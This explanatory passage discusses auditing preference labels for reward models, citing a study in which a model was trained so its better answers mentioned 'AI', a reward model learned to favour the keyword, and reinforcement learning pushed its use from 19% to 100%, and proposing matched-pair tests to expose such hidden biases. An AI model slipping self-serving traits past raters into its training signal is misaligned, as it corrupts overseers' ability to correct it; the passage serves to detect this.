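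With a small sample, a developer can afford to supervise raters more closely. It could pay for 400 labels from sessions where raters have no access to a chatbot and explain some of their choices aloud, then compare these with labels collected remotely. If the remote raters agree with the AI judge much more often than the supervised raters do, some of them may be copying a model's answers.

Honest human raters can still reinforce a bias that nobody wants. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse answers did not. In a survey, people chose an answer with the keyword over one without it in 36.05% of samples, and made the reverse choice in 1.31%. The figures for GPT-4.1 were similar, at 41.21% and 0.12%.

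Hahm and colleagues attribute these people's choices to the higher quality of the answers that contained the keyword, so they did not necessarily like the keyword itself. When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But a preference label doesn't record the reason for a choice, and a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of similar comparisons. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%.

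Correcting for human-minus-AI differences would do little here, because people and the judge make nearly the same choices, and collecting more labels on the model's ordinary answers would do little for the same reason. A developer who suspects that a model is promoting a grief-counselling app in its condolence notes should instead show raters pairs of notes that are identical except for the mention of the app. If people prefer the version without the mention and the reward model scores the version with it higher, the developer has found an error that the random sample would have missed.

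A developer with 1,000 labels might use 400 on random pairs, 100 on relabelling some of those pairs weeks later, 300 on hard cases and 200 on matched pairs that test a suspected bias. No study has established the best split. If the budget shrinks, the developer should cut the random pairs last, because they can reveal errors nobody thought to look for.
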